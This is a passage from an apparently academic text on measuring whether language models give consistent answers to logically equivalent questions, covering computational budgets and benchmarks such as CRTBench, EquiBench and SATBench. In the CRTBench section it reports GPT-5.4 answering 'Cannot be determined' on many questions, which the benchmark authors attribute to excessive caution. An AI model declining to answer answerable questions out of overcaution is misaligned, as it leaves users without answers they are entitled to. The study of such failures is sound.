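These results concern what a transformer could do with the best possible weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate such results to trained models. When a model fails on a task that fits its budget in theory, the cause may be its training, in which case the budget does not excuse the failure.

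### Three routes to consistency

A model that gives matching answers to an equivalence pair may have reached them in any of three ways:

- **Recognising the equivalence.** The model works out that the two versions say the same thing, for example by reducing both to a common form.
- **Answering each version correctly.** Two correct answers can't conflict, even if the model never notices that the questions are related.
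- **Recalling the equivalence.** The model has read that the two statements are equivalent and relies on that.

One route is enough. The cost that could excuse a mismatch is therefore the cost of the cheapest one:

$$c = \min(c_{\text{recognise}},\ c_{\text{answer}},\ c_{\text{recall}}).$$

The cost grades measure only the first of these. A pair can be in grade 4 and still leave the model with no excuse.

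In the grade 4 pair about the safe, for example, the first version is (p∧q)→r, "if both keys are turned, the safe opens", and the second is (p∧q)→(r or the 2,600 rota conditions). Suppose the question includes the facts that both keys were turned and the safe stayed shut, along with a rota that gives a value for each of the 600 letters. The first version is plainly false. The second is also false, because breaking one condition is enough to make it false and the rota must break at least one.

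To find that condition, the model checks the list in order, which takes at most 7,800 look-ups, three for each condition. At five tokens per look-up, that is at most 39,000 tokens. A model with a budget of 50,000 tokens that calls the first version false and the second true has therefore made an avoidable mistake, which the missing proof does not explain.

If the question asks whether *any* rota could meet the conditions, answering it correctly takes the same search as establishing the equivalence, so the model's limited budget may excuse its inconsistency.

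Recognising that two questions are equivalent sometimes takes less computation than answering either one. Suppose the tester asks whether any rota could meet the 2,600 conditions, then asks again with the conditions in a different order. The model may be unable to answer correctly, but sorting the two lists shows that they are the same. If both lists appear in one conversation, the model should therefore be held to giving the same answer to both, even though its limited budget may excuse a wrong answer.

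Consistency is harder to demand across separate conversations, but the model could still put every list into a standard order and then work on it in the same way each time. It could also answer "cannot tell" both times, which takes no extra work. When each conversation has a fresh budget, a way of staying consistent is feasible if the work it requires in each conversation fits within that budget.

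### Recall and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says, in the version that Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, considers easiest to understand, that the number of primes up to n stays very close to a simple estimate, with an error not much larger than √n. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about divisors:

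$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n}\ln H_n \quad\text{for every whole number } n \ge 1.$$

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and $H_n$ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12, σ(n) is 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A calculator is enough to check a case like this, but no number of such checks proves the inequality.

Until November 2026, nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis or the inequality that Lagarias's theorem shows is equivalent to it. A model could still give both the same probability, because the equivalence had been published more than twenty years earlier. If a model knew the theorem but said it was 95% confident in the hypothesis and 60% confident in the inequality, the difficulty of proving the hypothesis did not excuse the inconsistency.

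On 20 November Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Anthropic's models, which is 17.4 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. Both statements are now theorems, so given the axioms of mathematics, each is also equivalent to "1 + 1 = 2". A model whose training ended in 2025 may recall the equivalence from 2002 but can't recall the new one.

How hard an equivalence is to recall therefore depends on the model as well as the pair, and no solver can measure it. The tester can ask the model whether it knows of the equivalence, in a fresh conversation after the main questions to avoid giving a hint. Recall also depends on wording, since a model that knows the theorem may not recognise the inequality if the tester writes it with unfamiliar symbols and leaves out Lagarias's name.

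### Solver steps, tokens and human ratings

The tester needs a unit of effort to decide whether a route fits the budget. Solver steps are useful because anyone can count them before the model answers. They suit the first route, and also the second when answering takes a search. They have the same drawbacks here as when they measure single items, such as overstating the effort that counting arguments take.

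Testers usually set the budget in tokens, so counting tokens makes the comparison direct. But the computation per token varies. Each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning involve about 50 million pairs of positions, and a token near the end takes more computation than one near the start. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model.

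Some designs do work that the count leaves out. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes anything. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), such a model can determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected without writing any reasoning, if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length.

The tester also should not treat the number of tokens the model used as the number the item requires, because the model may have written more than it needed to or stopped too early. The length of a checked, worked solution is a better estimate, but like the length of the shortest known proof, it is only an upper limit.

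Psychologists have measured effort differently, by asking people to rate it. In a 1984 study by Martin Braine, Brian Reiser and Barbara Rumain, people solved short problems about letters on an imaginary blackboard and rated how hard each one was. The psychologists had a list of inference rules that they thought came naturally to people, and they used the ratings to give each rule a difficulty weight. The total weight of the rules a problem needed predicted its rating well.

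Lance Rips, in work from 1983 and in *The Psychology of Proof* (1994), looked at accuracy instead. People judged whether conclusions followed from premises, and Rips estimated the chance that a person would have each rule available when needed. In this kind of model the chances multiply. If an argument needs one rule that people apply 90% of the time and another they apply 70% of the time, about 63% of people should see that the conclusion follows, not counting guesses.

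How hard people find an inference can differ sharply from how hard it is by the logical measures. The step from "Ann works" to "Ann works or Ben works" needs no suppositions, so it is at level 0 in D'Agostino's logics. Yet Rips found that people were very reluctant to accept steps of this form, perhaps because it is odd to say less than one knows. Braine and his colleagues left the rule off their list. The experiments also used arguments of only a few steps, so the weights can't be extended to a formula with 2,600 clauses.

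Like Cherniak's test of feasibility, ratings from people don't establish what a model can do within its budget. They are more useful for a score that measures reliance, because they help predict which contradictions a user would think impossible and so not check for.

They are more useful for a score about reliance, because they help predict which contradictions a user would assume are impossible and so wouldn't check for.

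### How to state a budget

A budget should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the test. "High reasoning effort" is too vague, since a provider can change what the setting means. The tester should report the maximum number of reasoning tokens for each question, and how many the model used, to show whether it ran out. A model that stopped after 900 of its 20,000 tokens did not. If the model loops its layers, the tester should also report the number of repetitions when the provider discloses it.

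The budget should specify tools in the same detail, stating which ones the model has, which versions, how many calls it may make and how long each call may run. A solver can do the search, so the model only has to translate the question into clauses and read the result. Web search mainly affects the third route, because a model that wasn't trained on Lagarias's theorem can look it up.

Ten attempts of 2,000 tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 20,000, but each starts from scratch. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain of reasoning can be worth exponentially many short ones. Taking the majority answer from ten such attempts may remove occasional slips, but it doesn't let the model finish a calculation that needs 15,000 tokens in a row. The tester should therefore specify the number of attempts, the length of each, and the rule for choosing the final answer.

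A complete statement of the budget can be short: "The model answers each question in a new conversation, with at most 20,000 reasoning tokens, one attempt, and no tools." If the tester replaces "no tools" with "one solver call of up to ten minutes", they need to recheck the grades, starting by running that solver on every pair in grades 3 and 4.

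## Testing cheap equivalences

Recognizing that a conditional and its contrapositive are equivalent takes very little computation, so a model's computational limits are a poor excuse for failing a grade 1 pair. Models still give mismatched answers on some of these pairs. Before counting a mismatch as a failure, a tester has to check that the two versions mean the same thing in English and that the model gives the same answer when asked each version twice.

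### Writing the pairs

It is safest to start with formulas and add the words later:

1. Write a few premises and a question, and work out the correct answer.
2. Apply one rewriting rule to one premise. Leave the other premises and the question alone.
3. Compare the old and new premises with the near-linear rewriting method or a truth table.
4. Put both versions into English.
5. Ask someone who hasn't seen the formulas to translate the English back. If the result doesn't match, fix the wording or drop the pair.

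In this example the second premise is always "Ann works", and the question is whether Ben works:

| First premise | Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| If Ann works, Ben works. | none | yes |
| Ben works if Ann does. | paraphrase | yes |
| If Ben does not work, Ann does not work. | contrapositive | yes |
| If Ann works, it is not the case that Ben does not work. | double negation | yes |
| Ann does not work, or Ben works. | "if" replaced with "or" | yes |
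| If Ben works, Ann works. | converse, not equivalent | the premises leave it open |

The paraphrase is a control. If a model fails on it as often as on the contrapositive, the logic is probably not the problem. The converse detects a model that outputs "yes" regardless of the premise.

Rewriting a premise can also change the inference the model has to make. With "If Ann works, Ben works", it can go straight from "Ann works" to "Ben works". With the contrapositive, "If Ben is off, Ann is off", it has to reason backwards that Ben can't be off, because then Ann would be off too. A model might fail at that inference even if it can recognize that the two premises are equivalent. To test whether it recognizes this, the tester can show it both premises in one conversation and ask if they are equivalent.

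### Where English departs from the formula

Some English conditionals have absurd contrapositives. "If there is a mistake in the essay, it isn't a big one" is sensible, but its contrapositive is "if there is a big mistake in the essay, there is no mistake in it". On the truth-table reading, both sentences rule out a big mistake and nothing else. Other conditionals suggest their converse. Someone told "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you £10" would normally expect the money only if they mow it, so a model that draws that conclusion is interpreting the sentence as most people would.

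The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature, meaning something a speaker conveys without strictly saying it. "Some of the staff work on Monday" is equivalent to "it is not the case that none of the staff work on Monday", but the first sentence more strongly suggests that some of them don't. A model asked whether anyone has Monday off might answer "yes" when given the first sentence and "cannot tell" when given the second.

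Negative questions are worse because their answers are ambiguous. When a lawyer asks "Is it not the case that Ann was at work?", "yes" means that she was, but taken literally it means that she wasn't. Testers can avoid this by presenting a statement and asking whether it is true or false.

### CRTBench

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 question families, with 50 in each of seven categories such as propositional logic, nested negation and statements about "all" and "some". Each family has a base question and four reformulations, and the model has to answer each with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct.

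Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. The scores are percentages, and "high" means that they set the model's reasoning effort to high instead of none:

| Model | Base questions | Whole families | Contra-positive | Double negation | De Morgan | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 100 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 100 | 98.0 |
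| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 100 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 100 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini passed 60.3% of families, where a family fails if any of its five answers is wrong. A model that got each question right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 59% of families. So roughly one in ten of GPT-5.4-mini's answers was wrong, and most of those errors were on contrapositives and double negations.

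Gu and Chen conclude that logical rewriting, not surface rewording, causes the failures. GPT-5.4-mini's results fit this conclusion, since it did far better on the passive voice than on contrapositives. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the passive voice than on either contrapositives or double negations.

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family score by 25 points. Prompting it to think step by step with reasoning effort off added only 1.4 points. For GPT-5.4, high effort did not change the family score, because large gains and losses cancelled out. Its score rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and from 84% to 98% on fallacies about conditionals, but fell from 92% to 20% on "all" and "some" questions.

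Nearly all of that fall came from abstentions. On the 250 questions in the "all" and "some" families, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it, and all of those answers were wrong according to the answer key. If they are excluded, high-effort reasoning raises the score on these families from 85.7% to 97.7%.

Gu and Chen attribute the abstentions to excessive caution. The model may instead have followed first-order logic more strictly than the answer key. In first-order logic, "all the night staff are trained" does not imply "some of the night staff are trained", because there may be no night staff. If the key lists inferences like this as valid, then "Cannot be determined" was the right answer. The examples printed in the paper don't include a family of this kind, so checking this requires the full data, which Gu and Chen plan to release once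 the paper is accepted.

"Cannot be determined" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the premises leave the matter open, which is a claim about logic and may be false, or that the model couldn't work out the answer, which is an honest report of its limits. A tester who wants to excuse only the second should offer them as separate options.

### Checking the items and the scores

Some of CRTBench's labels don't match the items. One nested-negation family starts from the question of whether cats are mammals. In the item labeled "contrapositive", the question is whether someone who denied this would be incorrect. The base question has no "if", so it has no contrapositive, and the item is a paraphrase with two negative words. The "passive voice" item in the same family, about whether the statement about cats is accurate, is in the active voice.

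In another family, the base question is whether an animal that is a mammal must be a dog. The item labelled as a negation flip, which is supposed to reverse the answer, asks whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The correct answer to both is "no". Gu and Chen gave the item the right answer, so it doesn't distort the family score, but 72.4% isn't a clean measure of how well GPT-5.4-mini handles contraposition.

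The family score measures correctness, which is stricter than consistency. A model that gave the same wrong answer to all five versions would fail the family without contradicting itself. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right, so such cases could account for at most about 4 of the 139 families it failed.

Even for GPT-5.4 at high effort, at most five of the 40 failed "all" and "some" families could have been wrong in the same way throughout, based on its abstention counts for each question type.

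The scores for single rewrites are harder to interpret. Gu and Chen define each one as the share of families in which the model answered both the base question and the rewrite correctly. Every family has a double negation, so under that definition the double-negation score can't be higher than the base-question score. Yet GPT-5.4 at high effort scores 95.4% on double negation and 92.9% on base questions. The double-negation score would make sense if it counted all matching answers, right or wrong, because the model often abstained on both versions.

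### Separating wording from noise

A model may change its answer even when the question stays the same. Suppose it says "yes" to one version of a question with probability p and to the other with probability q, in separate conversations. Its two answers then differ with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). If the tester asks the first version twice, the answers differ with probability 2p(1−p), and for the second version it is 2q(1−q). Subtracting the average of these two noise rates gives the excess disagreement:

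$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac12\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

If p and q are both 0.9, the model disagrees with itself on 18% of pairs, but the excess is zero because the wording made no difference. If p is 1 and q is 0.5, the disagreement rate is 50% and the excess is 25%. A tester who repeated only the first version would find no noise and put the excess at 50%, which is why both versions need to be repeated.

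Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next token, doesn't solve the problem, because small rounding differences on the provider's servers can still change an answer. A temperature of zero can also exaggerate the effect of wording. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% on one version and 49% on the other, its two answers will differ every time, even though the rewrite barely changed the probability. Gu and Chen used a temperature of zero for every model except o4-mini, which doesn't allow it, and reported no repeat runs.

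People's answers are noisy too. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) compares people's answers to reasoning problems with their answers on a retest. The expected distance on the study's scale was 11.5 between two people's answers and about 9 between one person's first and second attempts. Comparisons of models with people should therefore subtract a noise rate for both.

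Earlier language models were highly sensitive to changes with no logical content. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that details of prompt formatting, such as spacing and separators, could change LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 points. The passive-voice scores in CRTBench suggest that newer models handle rewording much better, though the benchmark's short template questions are an easy test.

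### Rewriting the rules of a longer deduction

Liu and colleagues did measure noise. They generated problems that give some facts about a person and some rules, and ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Solving one takes a chain of steps, each applying a rule to get a new fact. They then rewrote only the rules, by replacing "if" with "or", adding a double negation, or applying De Morgan's laws. A mixed version picks one of these three rewrites at random for each step.

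Liu and colleagues tested three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B), which changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of problems between the original and mixed versions. This was about 20 points more than when the models answered the original problems twice. That baseline covers only the original wording, so if the models' answers vary more between repeated runs on the rewritten problems, some of the 20 points is noise.

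They argue that the models failed to recognise equivalence, and that the rewritten problems were not simply harder. To support this, they compare the mixed version with the "or" version. Between the two versions, o3 switched from a correct to an incorrect answer on 12.5% of problems and from incorrect to correct on 10.8%. If one version were simply harder, they say, most of the switches should go in one direction.

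This comparison is between two rewritten sets, and we would expect near-symmetry if both were about equally hard. A model that got 88% of each set right, with unrelated errors, would switch from correct to incorrect on about 11% of problems and from incorrect to correct on about another 11%. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points from the original problems to the rewritten ones, and a fall that size requires many more switches to incorrect answers than to correct ones. The results show that wording affects the answers, but not whether the models missed the equivalence or had more trouble with each deduction.

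Some of the trouble may come from the English. One problem concerns Aurora, a film enthusiast. Let C stand for "Aurora collects videodisks", A for "she appreciates film history" and P for "she contributes to film preservation". The original rule is "if C or A, then P", and the rewrite has the form "it is not the case that C or A, or P". The other premises give "not C" and, in the intended reading, A. What follows about P depends on how much of the sentence the "not" covers:

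| Reading | What follows about P |
|---|---|
| (not (C or A)) or P | true |
| (not C) or A or P | uncertain |
| not (C or A or P) | false, but the premises now contradict each other |

Only the first reading is equivalent to the original. In a second rule from the same problem, people who study cinema "can appreciate" film history, but the "or" version drops the "can". A strict reader could correctly answer "uncertain" to the original and "true" to the rewrite. It is unclear how many of the problems have flaws like these, but a back-translation check would have caught both.

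Liu and colleagues also listed the equivalences in the prompt as rewriting rules, with explanations and formulas. On the mixed problems, Gemini's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.4% and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. Knowing that "if" can become "or" doesn't help much if the difficulty is in following the deduction or telling what the "not" applies to.

Training the model with decision diagrams worked better. The method converts each problem into a diagram, turns the diagram into a list of numbers, and feeds those numbers into the model's layers as it reads the question. Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on problems with "if" rules. With one form of reinforcement learning, the diagrams cut its rate of changed answers on mixed problems from 37.1% to 16.6%. With ordinary supervised training, they cut the rate from 19.0% to 15.8%. Giving the supervised model the same diagram as text in the prompt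 instead raised the rate slightly, from 19.0% to 21.3%.

Equivalent problems produce the same diagram, so the program that builds the diagram detects the equivalence before the model starts. A tester would have to declare this help as part of the model's budget. Even with it, the model changed its answer on about one in six mixed problems.

### Close variants and related questions

Newer models usually answer simple questions correctly, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four elementary questions, many of them about pictures. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. Their average was 85.8% when a family counted only if the model answered all its variants correctly across repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks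 AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

Two of these variants may have different correct answers, because they can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so they are not equivalence pairs. Errors in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had failed, which makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions. The test is useful here mainly because it combines repeated runs with variants. Even a model that made random errors on 3% of questions would get four in a row right only 89% of the time.

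*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models for contradictions among many related answers. The models compared every pair of items in a list, in both orders, for example by saying which of two events came first. The researchers estimated what share of the answers would have to change for all the items to fit on one timeline. On a list of 20 items, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7%, or 7 reversed answers out of 190 pairs. Some of the smaller models scored above 50%. The scores are upper limits, because finding the smallest number of changes is NP-complete.

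Another experiment by Lin and colleagues is closer to an equivalence test. They described a fictional map of 20 places in different ways and asked which places were further east or north. One description gave each place's coordinates, and another gave only the distance and direction from each place to the next. Both determine the same relative positions. GPT-4o made no errors with the coordinates, but with the chain of directions it got about 73% of the east–west comparisons wrong. DeepSeek-R1's error rate on the same comparisons rose from zero to 27%. o4-mini made no east–west errors with either description, but with the chain of directions it got about 3% of the north–south comparisons wrong.

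### Whether failures follow cost

Comparing the two ends of that chain means adding up 19 steps, whereas coordinates need only one comparison. So errors rose with the work needed to answer. Within CRTBench, the work needed explains much less. Contraposition, double negation and De Morgan's laws all belong in grade 1, yet GPT-5.4-mini's scores on them range from 72.4% to 100%. Cancelling a double negation is among the least demanding rewrites. It needs no suppositions in D'Agostino's logics, whereas De Morgan's laws can need one. Yet every model scored at least two points lower on double negation than on De Morgan's laws.

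The comparison isn't quite fair, because the De Morgan rewrites appear in only 50 families, while the double negations appear in all 350, including the nested-negation families, where GPT-5.4 did worst. In the 50 De Morgan families, GPT-5.4 got every question right, including the double negations. Liu and colleagues found no clear difference either. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers slightly more often on double negations than on De Morgan rewrites after supervised training, and slightly less often after each of two kinds of reinforcement learning.

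The number of negations could be part of the explanation. GPT-5.4 without reasoning failed half the nested-negation families, and these 25 failures were more than half of its 47 overall. But GPT-5.4-mini did much worse on contrapositives than on double negations, though each typically adds two negations. Having to reason backwards may explain the rest.

Rare wording is another possible explanation. De Morgan's laws are standard in logic textbooks, but hardly anyone writes "it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals". After two of the three kinds of training, Llama's answers changed most often when "if" was rewritten as "or", which also produces odd English. Neither study measured how common its wordings are, so this remains a guess. Length may also matter, because stacked negations make a sentence longer.

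A tester can separate length from negation with four versions of one statement, all of them true:

| Statement | Words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals. | 3 | 0 |
| It is the case that it is true that cats are mammals. | 12 | 0 |
| It is false that cats are not mammals. | 8 | 2 |
| It is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. | 14 | 2 |

If length is the problem, the second statement should cause nearly as many errors as the fourth. If negation is the problem, the third should cause many more errors than the second, although it is shorter. The tester could check for rarity by comparing wordings that have the same number of negations but differ in how often they occur in a large text corpus.

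Extra computation helps on some of these pairs. High reasoning effort cut GPT-5.4-mini's failures on contrapositives from 27.6% to 5.5%. But in theory a model should be able to answer questions this short in a single pass, so the failures without reasoning probably reflect what the model learned in training, and limited computation doesn't excuse them.

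## Testing costly equivalences

When a model gives mismatched answers to a pair in grade 3 or 4, it may have lacked the computation to finish the necessary search. Testing this requires pairs that are certainly equivalent but take a lot of computation to check. The test maker can produce them with little computation by starting from the answer and working towards the question, while the model has to work in the opposite direction.

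### How to make a costly pair

One method is to chain many small rewrites. A program picks any condition C on the rota and any letter x, and replaces C with two conditions, "C or x" and "C or not x". The new list allows the same rotas, because the second condition reduces to C when x is true and the first does when x is false. The program can do this hundreds of times, splitting some of the new conditions again, and then shuffle the list. Its log, read backwards, is a proof with one resolution step for each split. A model that sees only the first and last lists has to work out which conditions to recombine.

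Random rewriting often produces easy pairs, even when the log is long. For example, if the program splits every condition on the same letter, that letter appears throughout and makes the rewriting easy to spot. The tester therefore still has to run each finished pair through the grading procedures.

Another method uses compilers, which turn a program into a different program that does the same thing. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Some equivalent pairs come from a compiler step that deletes instructions with no effect. Others come from a superoptimiser, which searches for the fastest version of a piece of machine code. In one pair, the first program counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, and the second uses a single processor instruction. The superoptimiser rejects wrong candidates by running them on test inputs,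 then proves that the remaining one is equivalent. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but a test maker only needs transformations that are guaranteed to produce an equivalent program.

The maker can also disguise one problem as another through a reduction, a recipe that turns any instance of the first problem into an instance of the second with the same answer. Suppose a museum wants to post guards in its rooms so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. This recipe turns a rota question into a museum question:

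1. For each letter, draw two rooms, one for the letter and one for its negation, and join them with a corridor.
2. For each three-term condition, draw three more rooms, one for each term, and join each to the other two.
3. Join each room from step 2 to the room from step 1 that stands for the same term.
4. With n letters and m conditions, ask whether n + 2m guards are enough.

Each letter's corridor needs at least one guard and each triangle of rooms needs at least two, which uses all the guards. The position of each letter's guard determines whether the letter is true or false, and these values form a rota. Each triangle has one room without a guard, so the corridor from that room to the matching letter room must have a guard at the far end. That makes the term true, so the rota meets the condition. Conversely, any rota that meets all the conditions can be turned into a placement of the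 guards.

The shop's 600 letters and 2,600 conditions become a museum with 9,000 rooms and 16,200 corridors, and the question becomes whether 5,800 guards can watch every corridor. A computer can write out the museum problem almost instantly. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (2026) describes a library of recipes for such conversions. Each has a formula for the new problem's size and a second recipe for translating solutions back to the original problem.

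A model that sees both questions can recognise the equivalence without answering either, as it can with a reordered list of conditions. It only has to check that the museum matches the recipe.

### Planting the answer

Some tests also need questions with a known answer. To make a rota problem with a solution, the test writer can choose a rota first, write random three-term conditions, and keep those the rota meets. Checking each condition takes three look-ups, however hard the full set of conditions is to solve.

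However, this leaves evidence of the planted rota in the conditions. There are eight ways to place the negations in a condition on three given letters, and the planted rota breaks only one of them. Across the other seven, each term matches the rota four times and clashes with it three times. Each letter occurs about 13 times in the shop's list, so a model could guess its planted value correctly about 70% of the time just by counting whether the letter appears more often with or without "not".

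The maker can avoid the trace by writing the conditions at random and letting a solver find the answer. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) did this with the solver MiniSat. The maker doesn't know the answer in advance, but has a much better tool for finding it than the model does.

### Agreement and accuracy

Many tests get harder from one level to the next and report how often models are right, which doesn't measure consistency. If a model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly in each of two equivalent forms, its answers to the two forms could agree on as few as 20% of the questions, if it never gets both forms wrong, or as many as 100%, if it always gets both right or both wrong.

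Some studies test whether a model can recognise an equivalence by asking it directly whether two things are equivalent. This doesn't test whether the model gives matching answers when nobody mentions the equivalence.

### Programs and formal theorems

EquiBench asks for a direct judgement. Li, Wei and colleagues showed 17 models two programs at a time and asked whether they were equivalent. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, at 78.0%, where guessing would score 50%. The results varied a lot with the kind of pair:

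| How the two programs differ | Average lines of code | Mean accuracy, 17 models | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 70 | 76.4% | 88.2% |
| Algorithm | 82 | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Algorithm and variable names | 35 | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Superoptimised machine code | 14 | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Scheduling of work on a graphics chip | 437 | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Deleted instructions | 541 | 47.9% | 68.8% |

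The two kinds with the longest programs have the lowest mean accuracy, so length may explain much of the difference. Length can't explain all of it, since the machine-code programs are the shortest and are still harder on average than the programs with renamed variables. But the programming language also differs between kinds, and the benchmark doesn't measure how long a proof each pair needs.

Models also tended to call programs different when they looked different. On the graphics-chip programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. This bias might not matter in a consistency evaluation, because a model could answer questions about both programs correctly without noticing that they are equivalent. The version of o3-mini tested dates from January 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what models could do in late 2026.

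A more recent test uses GPT-5.6 Sol and mathematical statements in Lean. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) aims to check whether a formal statement written by a model matches a trusted version. Ordinary equivalence is too loose for this because it holds between any two theorems, so "5 is prime" would match "√2 is irrational".

Lean's stricter kinds of equality are too narrow a test of equivalence. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) gives the example that 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, as real numbers, are not equal by Lean's conversion rules alone, so someone has to supply a proof. *ProofBridge* (2025) has Gemini 2.5 Pro try the conversion rules first and, if that fails, look for a proof that each statement implies the other.

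SemantEq instead accepts a pair only if a chain of permitted steps leads from each statement to the other. The steps are logical rearrangement, rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" from Lean's library, changing variables, and certain ways of weakening a statement. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote proofs in both directions, and a program checked that they used only these steps, with a few recorded exceptions. With the best prompt, 330 of 407 equivalent pairs passed. A search program without a language model found proofs for 266, and giving it 8.9 times as much computing time added at most three pairs. Many of the pairs it missed seem to need a step it can't take, such as constructing a new object, so more search would not help.

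The checker accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had proved both directions for more than 40 of them when the prompt let it take shortcuts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study's own programs influenced which pairs went into the group. The pairs were originally labelled equivalent, and Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues reviewed most of them because the programs had not accepted them, although people made the final decisions. The study also measures how well a model can find proofs, not whether its answers to the two statements agree.

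### Satisfiability and constraint puzzles

In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned lists of clauses into 2,100 short story puzzles, such as one about musicians choosing which genres to perform. They asked models whether all the conditions in each puzzle could hold together. The best model overall, o4-mini, was right 89.4% of the time. On puzzles with 31 to 50 conditions, it was right 91.1% of the time when a solution existed and 65.0% of the time when none did.

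These scores measure accuracy, and the harder puzzles are also longer. Longer puzzles do not always need more search. The smallest set of conflicting conditions always has more conditions than letters, but the average SATBench puzzle has 35.8 letters and only 20.6 conditions, so many of the letters in a typical impossible puzzle probably play no part in the conflict. The model's main difficulty may be finding the few conditions that clash.

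Wei and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly judged 83.0% of the solvable puzzles to be solvable, but gave a valid solution for only 46.1%. So a model can be right and consistent without having done the search. *ZebraLogic* (2025), another puzzle benchmark, contains only solvable puzzles, so it can't be used to test whether a model recognises an impossible one.

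Random three-term conditions give a tester more control over how much computation a problem takes. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) explains that a random list is equally likely to be possible or impossible to satisfy at a critical ratio of about 4.267 conditions per letter. Zhang and colleagues gave models lists on 75 letters at five ratios, from 3.5 to 5.5. A solver needed the most steps near the critical ratio and fewer on either side. If the models' errors rose with the number of steps, they should have been most common near that ratio.

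Most models called almost every list satisfiable, so their accuracy was high at the lowest ratio of conditions to letters and close to zero at the two highest. GPT-5 and o1 did better at high ratios, but neither matched the solver's pattern. The number of letters stayed the same while the number of conditions rose from about 260 to 410, so the lists also got longer as the ratio increased.

Zhang and colleagues made pairs of almost identical lists of conditions, one satisfiable and one not, and counted how often a model got both right, to catch models that always give the same answer. GPT-5 got both right for 79% of pairs with 25 letters and 35% of pairs with 50, though about 80% of its runs at 50 letters timed out. It still did well at 50 letters when the conditions had only two terms, a case that can be solved in linear time. This fits the idea that the amount of computation required matters,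 but two-term conditions are also shorter.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement. They turned their lists into vertex-cover problems (the same question as in the museum problem) and problems about packing objects in three dimensions. Across all the models, answers to the original and disguised versions matched on 75.3% of the vertex-cover pairs and 80.2% of the packing pairs. When the two answers differed, the answer to the original was right 73% of the time for vertex cover and 53% of the time for packing.

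A model that answered "satisfiable" at random 89% of the time, without reading either version, would reach 80% agreement. Many of the models were biased towards "satisfiable", so the agreement rates are weak evidence that they recognised or solved anything. The rates are also raw, with no noise rate subtracted. The museum recipe turns 25 letters and 100 conditions into 350 rooms and 625 corridors, so a model could fail on the disguised version just because it is long.

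### Disguised planning and coding problems

Renaming is a much simpler way to disguise a problem. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a robot hand has to stack blocks in a given arrangement. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced more and more of the action and relation names with meaningless ones. The blocks, the possible moves and the shortest plans stayed the same. Qwen 2.5-72B produced a valid plan for 67.5% of the tasks with the original names and 40.0% with every name replaced.

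Debnath and colleagues report success rates rather than task-by-task agreement, but the outcome must have changed on at least 11 of the 40 tasks to produce those rates. A program with a list of the new names could restore the original ones in one pass, so this equivalence takes little computation to recognize. Renaming still had a large effect, although 40 tasks is a small sample and the nonsense names may use more tokens.

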